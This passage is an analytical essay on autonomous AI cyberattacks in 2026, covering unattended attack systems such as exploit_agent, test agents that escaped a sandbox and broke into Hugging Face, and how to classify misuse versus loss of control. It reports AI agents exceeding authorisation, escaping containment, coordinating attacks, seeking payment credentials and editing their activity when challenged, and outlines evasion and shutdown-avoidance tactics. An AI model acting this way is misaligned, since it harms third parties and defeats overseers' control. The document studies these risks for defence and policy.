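M is the number of tasks people give to agents in a year, and q, as before, is the chance that an agent starts an unordered attack during one of them. The chance of success, p′, and the damage, D′, may differ from those of ordered attacks. An uplift trial provides evidence about the first term only.

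The July incident shows how hard q is to estimate. About 700 of the tens of thousands of agents attacked, which would be 3.5% if OpenAI had launched 20,000. But most of the 700 joined an attack that others had begun, and very few may have been willing to start one alone. It is probably better to count this as one attack with 700 participants. Counted that way, the message board mattered mainly because it raised p′. METR thinks the agents on the board achieved things together that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have, even if it ran for a long time. Keeping agents apart can therefore make an attack less likely to succeed even if it doesn't change how many agents would start one.

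A low q may not be enough if M is very large. In the earlier invented example of ten million tasks a day, one unordered attack per 100,000 tasks meant 100 attempts a day. M also rises whenever a company sells more access to its agents, whereas the number of criminals does not.

Different measures also affect the two terms. Developers can lower q by training agents to stop when a task is impossible, and OpenAI says it is now doing this. Sandboxes, monitoring and the victim's defences lower p′. The victim's defences work the same way whether or not a person sent the intruder. Fear of punishment can't lower q directly, because an agent has no career or freedom to lose, but it may make companies run their tests more carefully.

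In the espionage campaign of September 2025, people who wanted to steal information told Claude that it was doing authorised security testing. In July 2026 the testing was authorised, but the agents went beyond it. No person supplied the skill or followed the attack as it happened, so those parts of the human-attacker assumption were also wrong.

OpenAI advises defenders that "organizations should no longer assume that sophisticated cyber operations require continuous human direction". The September 2025 campaign, which involved only four to six critical human decisions, had already given defenders reason to doubt this assumption. The July attack justifies a stronger warning because no human directed it at Hugging Face at any point. OpenAI also expects criminals to build such groups of agents and use them on purpose. A person would then be involved in the attack, but their part might end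 at the launch.

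## July to December 2026: attack systems that run unattended

Some criminals were leaving attacks to agents before OpenAI's warning. In late June 2026 an AI agent broke into a company's server through a known flaw in Langflow, a program for building AI applications. According to *JADEPUFFER* (2026), a summary of the case by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the agent explored the network, collected login credentials and searched for sensitive data. It then encrypted and wiped the company's production database, the one in everyday use.

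SiliconANGLE's *AI agent exploits Langflow in first fully autonomous ransomware attack* (2026) reports on JadePuffer, a ransomware operation that the cloud security company Sysdig documented and named. Sysdig considers it the first that an agent carried out from start to finish. The agent also broke in, which New York University's 2025 ransomware prototype did not do.

"From start to finish" may be too strong. Mishcon de Reya writes that the agent acted autonomously "after initial deployment", which implies that a person launched it. CyberScoop's *Sysdig clocks first documented case of agentic ransomware* notes that the agent did not accomplish every step. The timing of the other steps matters, because an attack can still count as unattended if a person rented a server beforehand, but not if a person told the agent halfway through which database to encrypt. The wiping is also a little odd,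 because a victim who can't get its data back has no reason to pay. Perhaps nobody was checking the agent's decisions, or the attacker didn't care.

### Taiwan and a campaign run by Telegram

In early July, agents attacked Taiwan's government. Paganini (2026) reports in *China-Linked Hackers Use AI Agents in Autonomous Attack on Taiwan* that the attackers used eight agents in a tool built entirely from publicly available tools, and that it changed tactics by itself when it got stuck. The Israeli security company Dream discovered the operation and disclosed it in August. Liu reports in *Hackers used autonomous AI agents to attack Taiwan* that the agents mapped 21 government systems, cracked 85 accounts and extracted about 2,500 personnel records over four days. Experts believe it was the first known fully autonomous attack on government agencies, Liu writes.

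Taiwan's own investigators disagreed, finding that the hackers had combined manual operations with agent-assisted attacks, according to Al-Monitor (2026). SC Media's *Taiwan confirms AI-assisted cyberattack on government systems* noted that many security professionals also stopped short of calling the operation fully autonomous.

The Taiwanese finding probably deserves more weight on this point because the investigators were looking at their own government's systems. The published totals don't settle the matter, since 85 accounts cracked in four days is less than one an hour, which a few people with ordinary password-guessing software could manage. Experts suspect Chinese hackers sent the agents to Taiwan, but neither Dream nor the government would confirm it.

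Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described a campaign in which a Chinese-speaking attacker used the messaging app Telegram to direct an agent running on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The agent looked for vulnerable targets, found tools for attacking them and started attacks without human intervention. But the impact that Unit 42 could confirm came from attacks carried out by hand. A headline about an "autonomous hacking campaign" may therefore refer mostly to attempts by an agent, while a person did the successful break-ins.

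### Tools that anyone can download

In late August attackers exploited two previously unknown flaws in print management software from the Australian company PaperCut. Riley (2026), in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*, reports that security researchers used language models to produce working exploits within a day of the flaws becoming public. Four days after the disclosure, the security company GreyNoise was tracking a campaign that hit hundreds of organisations, probably with exploits that models had built. Riley adds that in one network the attackers gained administrator control within minutes of first getting in. *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* (Information Age, 2026) reports that the attackers also used models to test known flaws and compile lists of targets.

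Other attackers used open-source frameworks that security professionals had written for penetration testing. One of these, CAIRN, appeared in an intrusion against the US aerospace sector. From late August to early October, someone used a customised version of another, PentAGI, to scan a wide range of organisations in Asia for weaknesses. Riley says these frameworks automate separate steps of an intrusion rather than all of it.

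On 13 November the FBI warned that attackers had used a third framework, ARTEX, since at least August against organisations in finance, government, defence, healthcare, energy and other sectors (Markovic, 2026, *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*).

Developers may have written these frameworks only to help companies find their own weaknesses, but attackers can download them instead of building their own. One Chinese-linked group was nevertheless building its own framework, probably for espionage, possibly because spies care more than other attackers about staying hidden. Google's analysts say the current frameworks "trade stealth for velocity" and leave traces that make attackers easier to catch.

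### exploit_agent

In September Google said it had not seen a fully autonomous system attack real targets, although Sysdig and Dream had each announced one by then. Either Google did not accept those cases as fully autonomous, or it was speaking only of what its own analysts had seen. On 16 November it reported exploit_agent, a system it did consider autonomous.

The system takes advantage of how companies repair software. When a company fixes a flaw, it publishes new code, called a patch. Anyone can compare the new code with the old to get a good idea of where the flaw was, but the patch protects only the computers that have it installed. Specialists call a flaw that has a patch an n-day, as opposed to a zero-day, which has none.

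exploit_agent makes this comparison continuously for popular web applications. When a patch appears, language models work out what it repairs and draft an exploit, and the system runs the exploit automatically. It can use several models, both from leading AI companies and on the attacker's own machines. Google thinks attackers may find this more efficient than looking for zero-days, according to Riley, because there is only a limited amount of material to search.

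In this kind of attack, writing an exploit faster leaves more sites to attack because fewer have been patched. Suppose that 10,000 websites use an application and that, each week, half of those still vulnerable install the patch. An attacker who needs two weeks to write an exploit will find 2,500 vulnerable sites. One who needs a day will find about 9,060, more than three times as many, without being any better at breaking into each one.

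Google found exploit_agent on a staging server (a machine where attackers keep tools and prepare attacks) that the operator had left exposed to the internet. The server also held data stolen from victims and scripts for guessing passwords and exploring networks. Other scripts installed webshells, hidden programs that let an intruder control a web server, or removed webshells that rival attackers had left. Data about the victims suggested that the operator was mostly interested in French media, entertainment and education websites.

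The configuration file had comments in Russian. One labelled a set of language model access keys as for "auto-exploitation (exploit_agent pilot)", and "pilot" suggests that the operator was still trying the system out. Another was an instruction to enter the keys "right here, not in the chat". That sounds like a coding chatbot's wording, so an AI model may have produced part of the system at a Russian speaker's request. Google did not name a group or a state. Comments are easy to fake, but someone planting false evidence would probably not rely on an open server to get it found.

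The system can go from a patch to an attempted break-in without anyone's approval, and the operator doesn't need to know which flaw it will use. Someone could start exploit_agent in October, and it could attack a website in November through a flaw that nobody had heard of when the agent started. In the 2025 espionage campaign, by contrast, a person approved each exploitation.

### How much of the intrusion ran unattended

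News reports differed on how much Google had found. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, wrote that no human was involved at any stage of the intrusion. Markovic and Riley claimed only that the system no longer needed a person to turn a patch into a working attack.

Google's wording fits the narrower claim better. In the passage Otto quotes, Google says that attackers had managed "to fully automate vulnerability discovery and exploitation". Kelli Vanderlee, who co-wrote the Google report, told Information Age that this included using the flaw to get into organisations. Craig Costello, a computer scientist at Queensland University of Technology, said only that the system was meant to attempt break-ins by itself once a fix was public.

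This covers the first four of the seven stages in Lockheed Martin's kill chain, ending with exploitation. The attacker still has to gain lasting access, open a channel for commands and steal the data. The server held scripts for some of this work, but we can't tell from them whether an agent or a person ran them. The stolen data also doesn't prove that exploit_agent gained the access needed to take it, because the operator could have got in by guessing passwords.

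Google did not disclose how many organisations the system had successfully attacked (Matthews, 2026, *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'*). Some exploits written by AI fail. After two flaws in PHP, a programming language for websites, were patched on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days, and most did not work. A system that runs its own exploits can discard the ones that fail, but defenders may notice the failed attempts.

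There is therefore good evidence that someone built a system to break into websites without supervision, and Vanderlee's statement indicates that it got into some. The evidence that a whole theft ran unattended is weak. OpenAI's agents had already broken into Hugging Face without human direction in July, so this was at most the first such attack that someone intended.

The table compares exploit_agent with the other cases.

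| Case | Who chose the targets | Who built the system | Did anyone approve steps? | What the attackers got | Who reports it | What the evidence does not show |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JadePuffer | Unclear | An unidentified attacker | The agent did not do every step | Credentials, and control of a database that the agent wiped | Sysdig | That nobody stepped in after the launch |
| Taiwan | Presumably the attackers | The attackers, from public agents | People did some of the work | 85 accounts and about 2,500 personnel records | Dream and Taiwan's government | That the agents worked alone, or who sent them |
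| DeepSeek campaign | The agent, under a person's direction | The attacker, with an existing framework | Not for starting attacks | Confirmed impact only from manual attacks | Unit 42 | That the agent's own attacks succeeded |
| PaperCut | Attackers, with lists that models compiled | Unidentified attackers | Unclear | Access to networks, in a campaign that hit hundreds of organisations | GreyNoise and Google | How much the models did without people |
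| exploit_agent | Probably the operator | Probably a Russian speaker | Not between the patch and the attempted break-in | Data from an undisclosed number of victims | Google | That anything after the break-in ran unattended |

Anthropic (November 2025), Sysdig, Dream and Google each had a case that somebody announced as a first. Axios had already called the 2025 espionage campaign "fully automated" in *The age of AI-powered cyberattacks is here* (2025), although the campaign involved human approvals. The later claims can all be true if each case is the first of a different kind, such as ransomware or an attack on a government. But "fully autonomous" has meant something different almost every time, and the companies that announce these cases sell security products or AI models.

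### Attributing the rise in attacks to AI

Google counted 22 zero-days exploited in August 2026, according to Otto, compared with 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of 8 per month in 2025. The increase is probably more than chance. If exploited zero-days turned up independently at a rate of 11 per month, a month with 22 or more would occur about once in 37 years. However, they don't turn up independently, since the first PaperCut attack used two at once, and a single month is not enough to establish a trend.

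exploit_agent cannot explain this rise, because it starts from patches and a zero-day doesn't have one. If AI helped attackers find more zero-days, it must have been through other systems. In May Google reported the first known zero-day exploit that criminals had made with AI. SC Media's *Google reports first known AI-assisted zero-day exploit in the wild* explains that Google recognised the model's work partly from an invented severity score and comments that read like a tutorial. An attacker can delete such comments in seconds. Even when they remain, they are evidence of what wrote the code, and don't tell us who decided to use it or whether a person supervised the attack.

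Markovic writes that the numbers of reported flaws and exploits both nearly doubled between January and August. If attackers keep exploiting the same share of known flaws, the number they exploit rises with the number reported, even if their methods haven't changed. AI may still be part of the reason, since defenders such as researchers and software companies also use it to find flaws. The increase would then include flaws that attackers had already been exploiting unnoticed.

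Exploitation was already getting faster before Google found exploit_agent. *Demystifying AI Exploits* (Czarniak, 2026) cites a finding by Mandiant, Google's security unit, that the average time from patch to exploitation had fallen to minus seven days, meaning that attackers exploited flaws on average a week before the patch existed. This average doesn't tell us much about systems that start from patches, such as exploit_agent. If attackers exploited half of all flaws 30 days before the patch and the other half 16 days after it, the average would also be minus seven days, but exploit_agent could speed up only the second half.

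Ideally, a researcher would compare attackers who use AI with similar ones who don't. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, told ITPro that we can assume all attackers now use AI in some capacity. If he is right, the second group doesn't exist. The useful differences are in how much attackers use AI and for which steps, and victims can seldom see either.

Counts of confirmed AI attacks avoid some of these problems, but they may leave out many failed attacks. The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026) reports that Switzerland has confirmed its first five attacks with AI agents, of which four succeeded, two of them against critical infrastructure. The success rate of all such attacks may be lower than 80%, because victims have more reason to investigate a successful break-in than a failed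 attempt, and without an investigation, nobody may find out that an agent was involved.

There is stronger evidence that attacks have become faster than that their methods are new. Hultquist told Matthews that attackers still mostly target known, unpatched flaws, but much faster and on a larger scale. The 2026 cases largely fit that description. JadePuffer used a flaw catalogued in 2025, and exploit_agent depends on slow patching. Basic precautions such as installing patches promptly would therefore stop many of these attacks, though organisations have less time to take them.

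### What people still did

In each case in the table, and in the extortion case Anthropic reported in September, a person built the system or assembled it from existing parts, launched it, and wanted what it was meant to achieve. The intent still came from people, although the operator of exploit_agent might not learn who a victim was until after the break-in.

A person can supply that intent in very little time. If someone spends 100 hours setting up a system that then attacks 50,000 websites (both numbers are invented), they have spent about seven seconds on each website. Someone else may pay for the computing. Matthews reports that criminals used companies' cloud accounts to run AI systems, and that some of those companies faced more than $100,000 in fraudulent charges in a single day. At $20 of computing per attempt, as in the earlier example, $100,000 would pay for 5,000 attempts.

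The people behind these systems can still be caught, most likely through mistakes they make during setup. Google learned about exploit_agent because the operator left a server open. Arresting an operator might not stop the attacks at once, because the system could keep watching for patches until someone shut down its server or cut off its access to models.

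## Misuse or loss of control: sorting the new cases

If the police arrested the operator of exploit_agent and the system went on breaking into websites, people could reasonably disagree about whether the later attacks were misuse or loss of control. The operator wanted the attacks, which suggests misuse, but nobody would be directing the system any more and the operator couldn't switch it off from a cell, which sounds more like loss of control. People who used the older classification schemes rarely faced this choice, because whoever wanted the harm usually also controlled the system.

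### Five kinds of attack

Three questions help separate such cases: who intended the harm, who controlled the agent when it happened, and who could have stopped it. The table lists the answers for five kinds of attack.

| Kind of attack | Who intended the harm? | Who controlled the agent at the time? | Who could have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| With approval points (the espionage campaign of September 2025) | The operators | The operators, who approved the main steps | The operators, Anthropic by closing accounts, and the victims |
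| Unattended (exploit_agent) | The operator | Nobody, between the patch and the attempted break-in | The operator, if watching, the suppliers of models and servers, and website owners who installed the patch |
| Beyond the attacker's orders (no well-documented case) | The attacker intended some harm, but not this | The attacker, in part | The attacker, if they noticed in time, and the victims |
| Arising in a test (Hugging Face, July 2026) | No person | Nobody, although OpenAI was running the agents | OpenAI, by ending the runs, and Hugging Face |
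| Released with no means of recall (hypothetical) | Whoever released the agent | Nobody | No one alone, since defenders would have to find every copy |

JadePuffer's agent may have gone beyond its orders when it wiped its victim's database, but nobody has published the orders. Stuxnet, an older worm that sabotaged Iranian nuclear facilities, more clearly went beyond its target, infecting computers in several other countries. An agent's owner is less able to predict where it will go, because it chooses its own steps instead of following fixed instructions as Stuxnet did.

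The last row is hypothetical. Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, separates four kinds of activity and judges that two have happened, since agents have broken into other people's systems and out of their own containment. The other two, full escape and infiltration of an organisation by an AI insider, have not happened yet.

### Where the schemes disagree

The next table applies three schemes to these cases. The scheme in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* and the four areas of Shah and colleagues are familiar from the earlier debate. The third, from *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026), a paper on tracing agents to their owners, sorts harm by whether the operator was benign or malicious. The schemes were not designed with all five cases in mind, so some entries involve interpretation.

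| Kind of attack | *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Shah and colleagues | *Who Owns This Agent?* |
|---|---|---|---|
| With approval points | Malicious use | Misuse | Malicious operator |
| Unattended | Malicious use | Misuse | Malicious operator |
| Beyond the attacker's orders | Malicious use and malfunction | Misuse, perhaps with misalignment | Malicious operator |
| Arising in a test | Malfunction | Misalignment | Benign operator |
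| Released with no means of recall | Loss of control, under malfunctions | Misuse, unless the developer released it | Malicious operator |

None of the three schemes distinguishes an attack that pauses for a person's approval from one that runs unattended. This difference affects how many attacks one person can run and whether arresting that person would end them.

Risk classifications differ most over an agent that nobody can call back. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts loss of control under malfunctions, but it says that someone could design or instruct a system to undermine human control, perhaps out of malice. Such a system would be doing what that person wanted, so it's odd to call it a malfunction.

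Shah and colleagues define misuse as harm against the developer's intent. That works for a company deciding what to do about its customers, but not for a state that trains its own model and releases it as a weapon, because the state is the developer and wants the harm. The definition also makes it hard to say when a criminal's agent has exceeded its orders. If the agent runs on a commercial model, the developer wants neither the harm the criminal ordered nor the extra harm.

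Critch and Russell meant their five questions about a technology's creators for harm to a whole society. Under those questions, a larger version of the Hugging Face attack would count as "wilful indifference", because OpenAI expected its models to be risky but did not intend harm. That seems unfair to a company that was testing its models to measure that risk, though less so to one that resumed testing after several warnings.

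Automatic labels show the same uncertainty. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor of AI incidents that an AI system classifies. One entry, OECD's *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026), gives the cause as "malfunction and unauthorized use". Another from three days later, *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* (2026), gives it as "malfunction or misuse". These labels are not the OECD's official views, but a person using the older categories might also have been unsure which to choose.

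It is also unclear whether the Hugging Face attack was a loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* limits the term to cases in which regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible, but OpenAI could have ended the runs. The attack clearly fits the broader definition in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), under which developers lose control when they can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) found that existing definitions differed in many ways, so it proposed classifying loss of control by degree instead. Throughout the attack, OpenAI had the means to stop its agents but did not know that it needed to, and a useful definition would have to make clear whether that counts as control.

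### An accident carried out like an attack

The Hugging Face attack was an accident, judged by what OpenAI intended. Trend Micro, a security company, called it an "accidental rogue" because nobody had hijacked the models or deployed them maliciously. But the agents used much the same techniques as human attackers. Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure* lists exploiting flaws, stealing credentials, moving through the network and abusing trusted access.

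Most accidents with agents look quite different from the incident at Hugging Face, where the logs looked like those of a break-in. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent at Amazon's cloud business that was given a routine bug to fix in December 2025. The agent decided that the most efficient solution was to delete and rebuild the production environment, which caused a 13-hour outage. Someone reading the logs would probably see a mistake rather than an attack.

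Bollinger and colleagues interviewed 14 experts about how to detect AI systems operating outside human control. The experts had most confidence in monitoring network traffic to the cloud companies that run AI models. The most reliable signs in an agent's behaviour were doing far more than its task required and using government-level skill for a trivial purpose. The agents in the Hugging Face attack showed the second sign when they used previously unknown flaws to try to cheat on a test. But Hugging Face could not see their purpose, so this sign would have been more useful to OpenAI.

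Higgins (2026), in *There are no “rogue” AI agents*, objects to the word "rogue" because it excuses companies for behaviour they had not expected but had apparently not restricted either. He was writing mainly about other incidents, in which OpenAI's agents got into American and Australian government databases. His objection is weaker for the Hugging Face incident, where agents wrote in their reasoning that they had permission to attack only the test server.

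The explanation for an incident can change even when nobody disputes what the agent did. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026), a study that applies criminology to AI incidents, describes four cases in which Anthropic's models reached real systems during hacking exercises. The instructions said the models had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left the connection open. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 systems installed. The model then used credentials from one of those systems to get into a security company's database.

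Anthropic at first mostly blamed the set-up, partly because the models had written that they were in a simulation. In September it concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased towards that belief. Shah and colleagues distinguish a mistake from misalignment by what the system knew, so this conclusion moves the case towards misalignment. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised that its target was a real company but treated being able to reach it as permission to attack. It's hard to say whether that model knowingly did harm, and the company would have had no way to find out.

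### Highly autonomous cyber-capable agents

In March 2026 a group of researchers proposed a concept that doesn't depend on anyone's intent, the highly autonomous cyber-capable agent (HACCA). A HACCA is an AI system that can keep itself running and can start and carry out a long attack on a well-defended network without human supervision. It must be at least as skilled as an operation with ten experienced hackers, several months and up to $1 million. This is the middle level of a five-level RAND scale, whose top level represents an operation with as many as 1,000 people and $1 billion.

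The researchers expect such agents to need five tactics:

- Infrastructure: setting up and maintaining the computers and software that the agent runs on.
- Coordination: directing many copies of the agent and sharing information among them.
- Resources: getting more money and computing power.
- Evasion: avoiding detection and shutdown.
- Adaptation: changing its methods and improving its abilities as defenders respond.

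An attacker who stays involved can carry out some of the five tactics for the agent, for instance by renting the servers. An agent on its own needs all five, whether its owner meant it to be independent or lost control of it. Defenders may be unable to tell these two agents apart, which is the main reason for treating deliberate release and loss of control together. The two cases also overlap. Every contact with an agent can help investigators trace the attacker, so an attacker who wants to avoid arrest has a reason to give up control on purpose.

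The researchers describe three ways that an owner can accidentally lose control of an agent, so that a tool becomes an attacker. The agent may pursue something other than what its owner wanted, an enemy may take it over, or many agents may interact in ways that nobody predicted.

Of the proposed defences, making networks harder to break into, detecting agents and cutting off their computing power would work against both misused agents and agents that have escaped control, but a built-in off switch helps only if the owner wants to use it.

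Parts of these tactics have already appeared in separate incidents. OpenAI's agents coordinated through a message board. In Anthropic's exercise, Mythos 5 tried to use someone else's payment credentials and looked for cryptocurrency to buy a phone number. An agent in AISI's tests edited its earlier activity when someone challenged it. All of these agents still ran on computers that people provided, so those people could end the runs.

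The proposal includes a fictional scenario, set in 2029, in which an agent built by American intelligence agencies escapes from a test. OpenAI's agents got out of their sandbox months after the proposal's publication. The important difference is that the fictional agent had access to its own weights and could copy itself to other machines.

The researchers extended trends in the length of tasks that AI can complete, and estimated that HACCAs might become feasible between late 2028 and mid-2030. They assumed that such an agent would need to succeed half the time at tasks that take a person a working month, or about 192 hours. AISI's later figures suggest an earlier date. It estimated that the best models of April 2026 could complete tasks of about 14 hours with 80% reliability, given a large computing budget. Reaching 192 hours from there would take about 3.8 doublings, or until autumn 2027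 at 4.7 months per doubling. This extrapolation is at least as uncertain as the earlier ones, and an agent that can complete a long task may still be unable to keep running while people try to shut it down.

### Military agents

Dubber and Lazar had already combined attack and loss of control in 2025, when they wrote about agents that armed forces might build. They argue that people could lose control of such an agent long before anyone builds a superintelligence, either because a deployment goes wrong or because the agent escapes during development. A runaway battlefield robot eventually runs out of fuel and ammunition, but a program that can copy itself to new computers has no such limit, and its owners could not be sure they had deleted every copy.

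States would have reasons to build these agents anyway. An agent that can shut down another country's electricity or water is a powerful threat. A small state might also want a "dead hand" that retaliates automatically if an enemy destroys its government or cuts it off from the internet. The state would then intend the harm and deliberately give up control of the agent, so "misuse" and "loss of control" would each describe only part of the case.

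Dubber and Lazar define their agents by who builds them, while the definition of a HACCA depends only on what the agent can do, so it could belong to an army or a gang, or have no owner. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has no single category that fits either kind of agent. An agent that obeys its owner's order to attack belongs under malicious use, but the same agent belongs under malfunctions once the owner can no longer stop it, even if its code has not changed. The two kinds of risk also depend on some of the same abilities, since an agent that resists shutdown may need to attack the people trying to shut it down.

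One objection to the idea of a lost agent is that large models are hard to hide. The weights of a leading downloadable model take up hundreds of gigabytes, far more than an ordinary virus. Dubber and Lazar reply that thieves have taken hundreds of gigabytes from large companies without being detected in time. Their reply is reasonable for copying the model but weaker for running it, because that requires powerful processors that somebody is paying for and may be watching. The researchers who proposed HACCAs also doubt that people would permanently lose control of the early ones. Grouping the two cases together is useful for planning defences, but it shouldn't suggest that a lost agent is as likely as one that obeys a criminal.

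### Keeping the division

One response to these difficulties is to keep the old division, because intent still separates most cases. Shah and colleagues give the best argument for this. They distinguish misuse from misalignment by which actor has bad intent, because bad people and bad AI systems call for different remedies. Arresting someone at OpenAI would not have made its models less likely to attack Hugging Face, and better training at OpenAI would not stop a criminal who runs a downloaded model.

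Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, add that the two sets of remedies can conflict. They argue that many current techniques for making AI systems follow human goals plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. For example, an agent trained never to exceed its orders will be safer in a test, but it will also obey anyone who steals it more dependably. They write that some techniques could in principle reduce one risk without increasing the other, but developers need to know that both risks exist before they can look for such techniques.

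Knowing the operator's intent is much less useful while an attack is going on. Hugging Face locked the agents out by 13 July and did not learn until a week later that no person had wanted them there. For the victim, *Who Owns This Agent?* is right to put tracing the agent before judging its owner. The operator of exploit_agent has been arrested and their intent is clear, but the system is still running, so the old division between misuse and loss of control doesn't help there either.

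### Dropping the division

Others could argue that the division has failed because both kinds of attack depend on the same abilities and the same missing safeguards. Commentators already discuss them together. Furze (2026), in *Rogue AI*, lists the incidents in AI companies' tests alongside a case in which a group of agents took 2,500 personnel records from a government, although somebody presumably wanted those records, which would make that case misuse.

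Lemieux and Abouzeid provide a way to examine the missing safeguards, using three roles from criminology. A handler restrains a potential offender, a place manager controls the setting, and a guardian protects the target. All three failed in July. OpenAI had no monitor reading the agents' reasoning, its internal software repository gave them a way onto the internet, and Hugging Face's security system connected the signals but did not alert the staff on call. In AISI's incident, by contrast, the human guardians succeeded because a maintainer refused the malicious code. Lemieux and Abouzeid assign the duty of prevention to whoever holds each role, regardless of their intent.

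This works well for two of the three positions in a deliberate attack. The companies that rent servers to exploit_agent's operator are place managers, and the owners of unpatched websites are guardians. But the person best placed to act as the handler is the attacker, who does not want to restrain the agent. Lemieux and Abouzeid also excluded human-directed misuse from their 18 incidents, so their study cannot show that the same failures cause both kinds of attack.

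Better defences reduce the harm both from attacks that a person ordered and from attacks that an AI agent made without orders. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first kind causes $90 million of harm a year and the second $10 million. Defences that halve the success rate of both would save $50 million. Arrests that halve the number of willing attackers would save $45 million, and training that makes agents half as likely to attack without orders would save $5 million. The defences are worth having even if nobody sorts the attacks into the two kinds. To choose between arrests and training, a government needs to know how much harm each kind causes, which nobody currently knows.

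### Two scales

A third option is to replace the division with two scales, one for human intent and one for human control. The intent scale would run from people who wanted this particular harm, to those who wanted some other harm, to those who wanted none. The control scale would run from people who approve the agent's main steps, to those who watch it and can stop it, to those who can stop it but aren't watching, to those who have no way to stop it.

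On these scales, the 2025 espionage campaign and exploit_agent have the same intent but different amounts of control. The Hugging Face attack is close to exploit_agent on control but at the opposite end on intent. A "dead hand" combines full intent with no control, and an attack that exceeds its orders falls somewhere in the middle. The scales describe these cases better than the old division, and an agent can move along the control scale during an attack without anyone having to reclassify the case.

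The scales have problems too. "Control" is ambiguous unless one specifies who has it. In September 2025 the spies controlled Claude, while Anthropic, which had built it, could only close their accounts. Less control also doesn't always mean more danger. A criminal who firmly controls an agent may do more damage than one whose agent keeps straying from its task, so the second scale measures risk only when read with the first.

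The scales also leave out the agent's own behaviour. The Amazon agent that deleted a production environment and the agents that attacked Hugging Face would get similar ratings, since nobody wanted the harm and nobody stopped it in time. But many of OpenAI's agents continued after writing that they had no permission, which should worry a developer more than the Amazon agent's clumsy repair. Lemieux and Abouzeid record six features of each incident, including whether the agent had authorisation, whether it hid what it was doing and whether a person could have overruled it.

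The two scales are probably the best short description of an attack, if investigators also record what the agent did when it reached the limits of its permission. Intent still matters when deciding whom to deter and what to retrain. Dropping the division between misuse and loss of control makes sense mainly for network owners, who have to keep out every intruder.

### Competition and supervision

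Someone who takes the structural view would ask why so many agents had so little supervision. The usual answer is competition. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says organisations may spend less on safeguards that are costly or slow when they expect early adoption to bring a lasting advantage. Dubber and Lazar expect an arms race to push states into fielding military agents before fully testing them. OpenAI has said it doesn't believe the industry can responsibly continue "scaling at maximum speed for much longer".

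There is less evidence that competition caused the July attack. OpenAI had not extended its customers' protections to its own tests, and it resumed testing after a partial repair, which is consistent with a company in a hurry. But AISI, a government body with no models to sell, had also switched off the filters and failed to notice its agents' behaviour for up to three days. Whether or not they have competitors, testers have to remove some safeguards to find out the most a model can do, but they don't have to stop monitoring it.

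Under Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test, a risk is structural if changing one person's or organisation's behaviour would barely affect it. The Hugging Face attack does not meet this test, because it would probably not have happened if OpenAI had acted on the problems that one of its teams noticed in late May. The year's incidents as a group come closer, because OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI all had agents attack outsiders, and the incidents at Anthropic and AISI would still have happened if OpenAI had been more careful.

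Competition may explain why several organisations made similar choices, but it does not excuse them, because each could have chosen differently. Werner, in *When the attacker has no human left to catch*, points out that a company in OpenAI's position chose to build an autonomous system and test it with fewer restrictions, then failed to contain it.

Attackers compete too, so criminals who keep approval points will tend to lose victims to those who remove them. In the earlier example of 10,000 vulnerable websites, half of the sites still unpatched installed the patch each week. An attacker who waited one day for a person to approve the exploit would lose about 9% of the targets to patching alone. Rivals might take more, and exploit_agent's operator already had scripts for removing hidden programs that other intruders had left.

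## Legal responsibility when no person gave the command

An attacker who removes the approval points from an agent remains subject to criminal law. Computer crime statutes usually require that a person knowingly or intentionally accessed a system without permission, and someone who builds an agent to break into websites plainly intends that access. The law is much harder to apply to a company whose agents break into systems when nobody asked them to.

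### Attackers who launch a system and leave it running

The main American computer crime statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, punishes anyone who "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization" and obtains information that way. Another clause covers a person who "knowingly causes the transmission of a program, information, code, or command" and intentionally causes damage by doing so. Neither clause requires the person to be at the keyboard or to know who the victim will be.

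The operator of exploit_agent might object that the system chose the flaw and ran the exploit. An American appeals court considered a similar case in *United States v. Morris* (1991). In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, had released a program that spread across the early internet by guessing passwords and exploiting flaws. It copied itself far more often than he had expected and crashed many of the computers it reached. The court upheld his conviction, ruling that prosecutors had to prove that he intended the unauthorised access, but did not have to prove that he intended the damage.

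The current act keeps that rule for some offences and sets heavier penalties if the person was reckless about the damage. So if JadePuffer's agent wiped the victim's database against the operator's wishes, the operator could still be guilty of causing that damage.

The legal position is different if the person never wanted a break-in. Suppose an employee tells an agent to collect competitors' prices, and the agent guesses a password to reach a private price list. The agent's access was unauthorised, but the employee did not intend it, so the intent required for the crime is missing.

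### Developers whose agents attack during a test

OpenAI was in much the same position in July 2026. It wanted its agents to break into a test target that it was entitled to attack, and did not want them to enter Hugging Face's systems. Under the federal act, neither carelessness nor recklessness about unauthorised access is enough for liability.

A prosecutor could argue that OpenAI was wilfully blind, meaning its staff thought an intrusion highly probable and deliberately avoided finding out. Staff had seen agents reach the internet in May and exchange messages in June. But before it resumed testing, OpenAI fixed the flaws it had found, which looks more like an inadequate repair than deliberate ignorance.

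California's computer crime statute is worded slightly differently, covering anyone who "knowingly and without permission accesses or causes to be accessed" a computer. "Causes to be accessed" makes it matter less whether the company or its agents accessed the computer, but the company must still have acted knowingly. The earlier warnings are strong evidence of this if the company only had to know that its agents were getting out and would probably enter someone's computers, but not if it had to know that they were inside Hugging Face, since it learned that a week too late.

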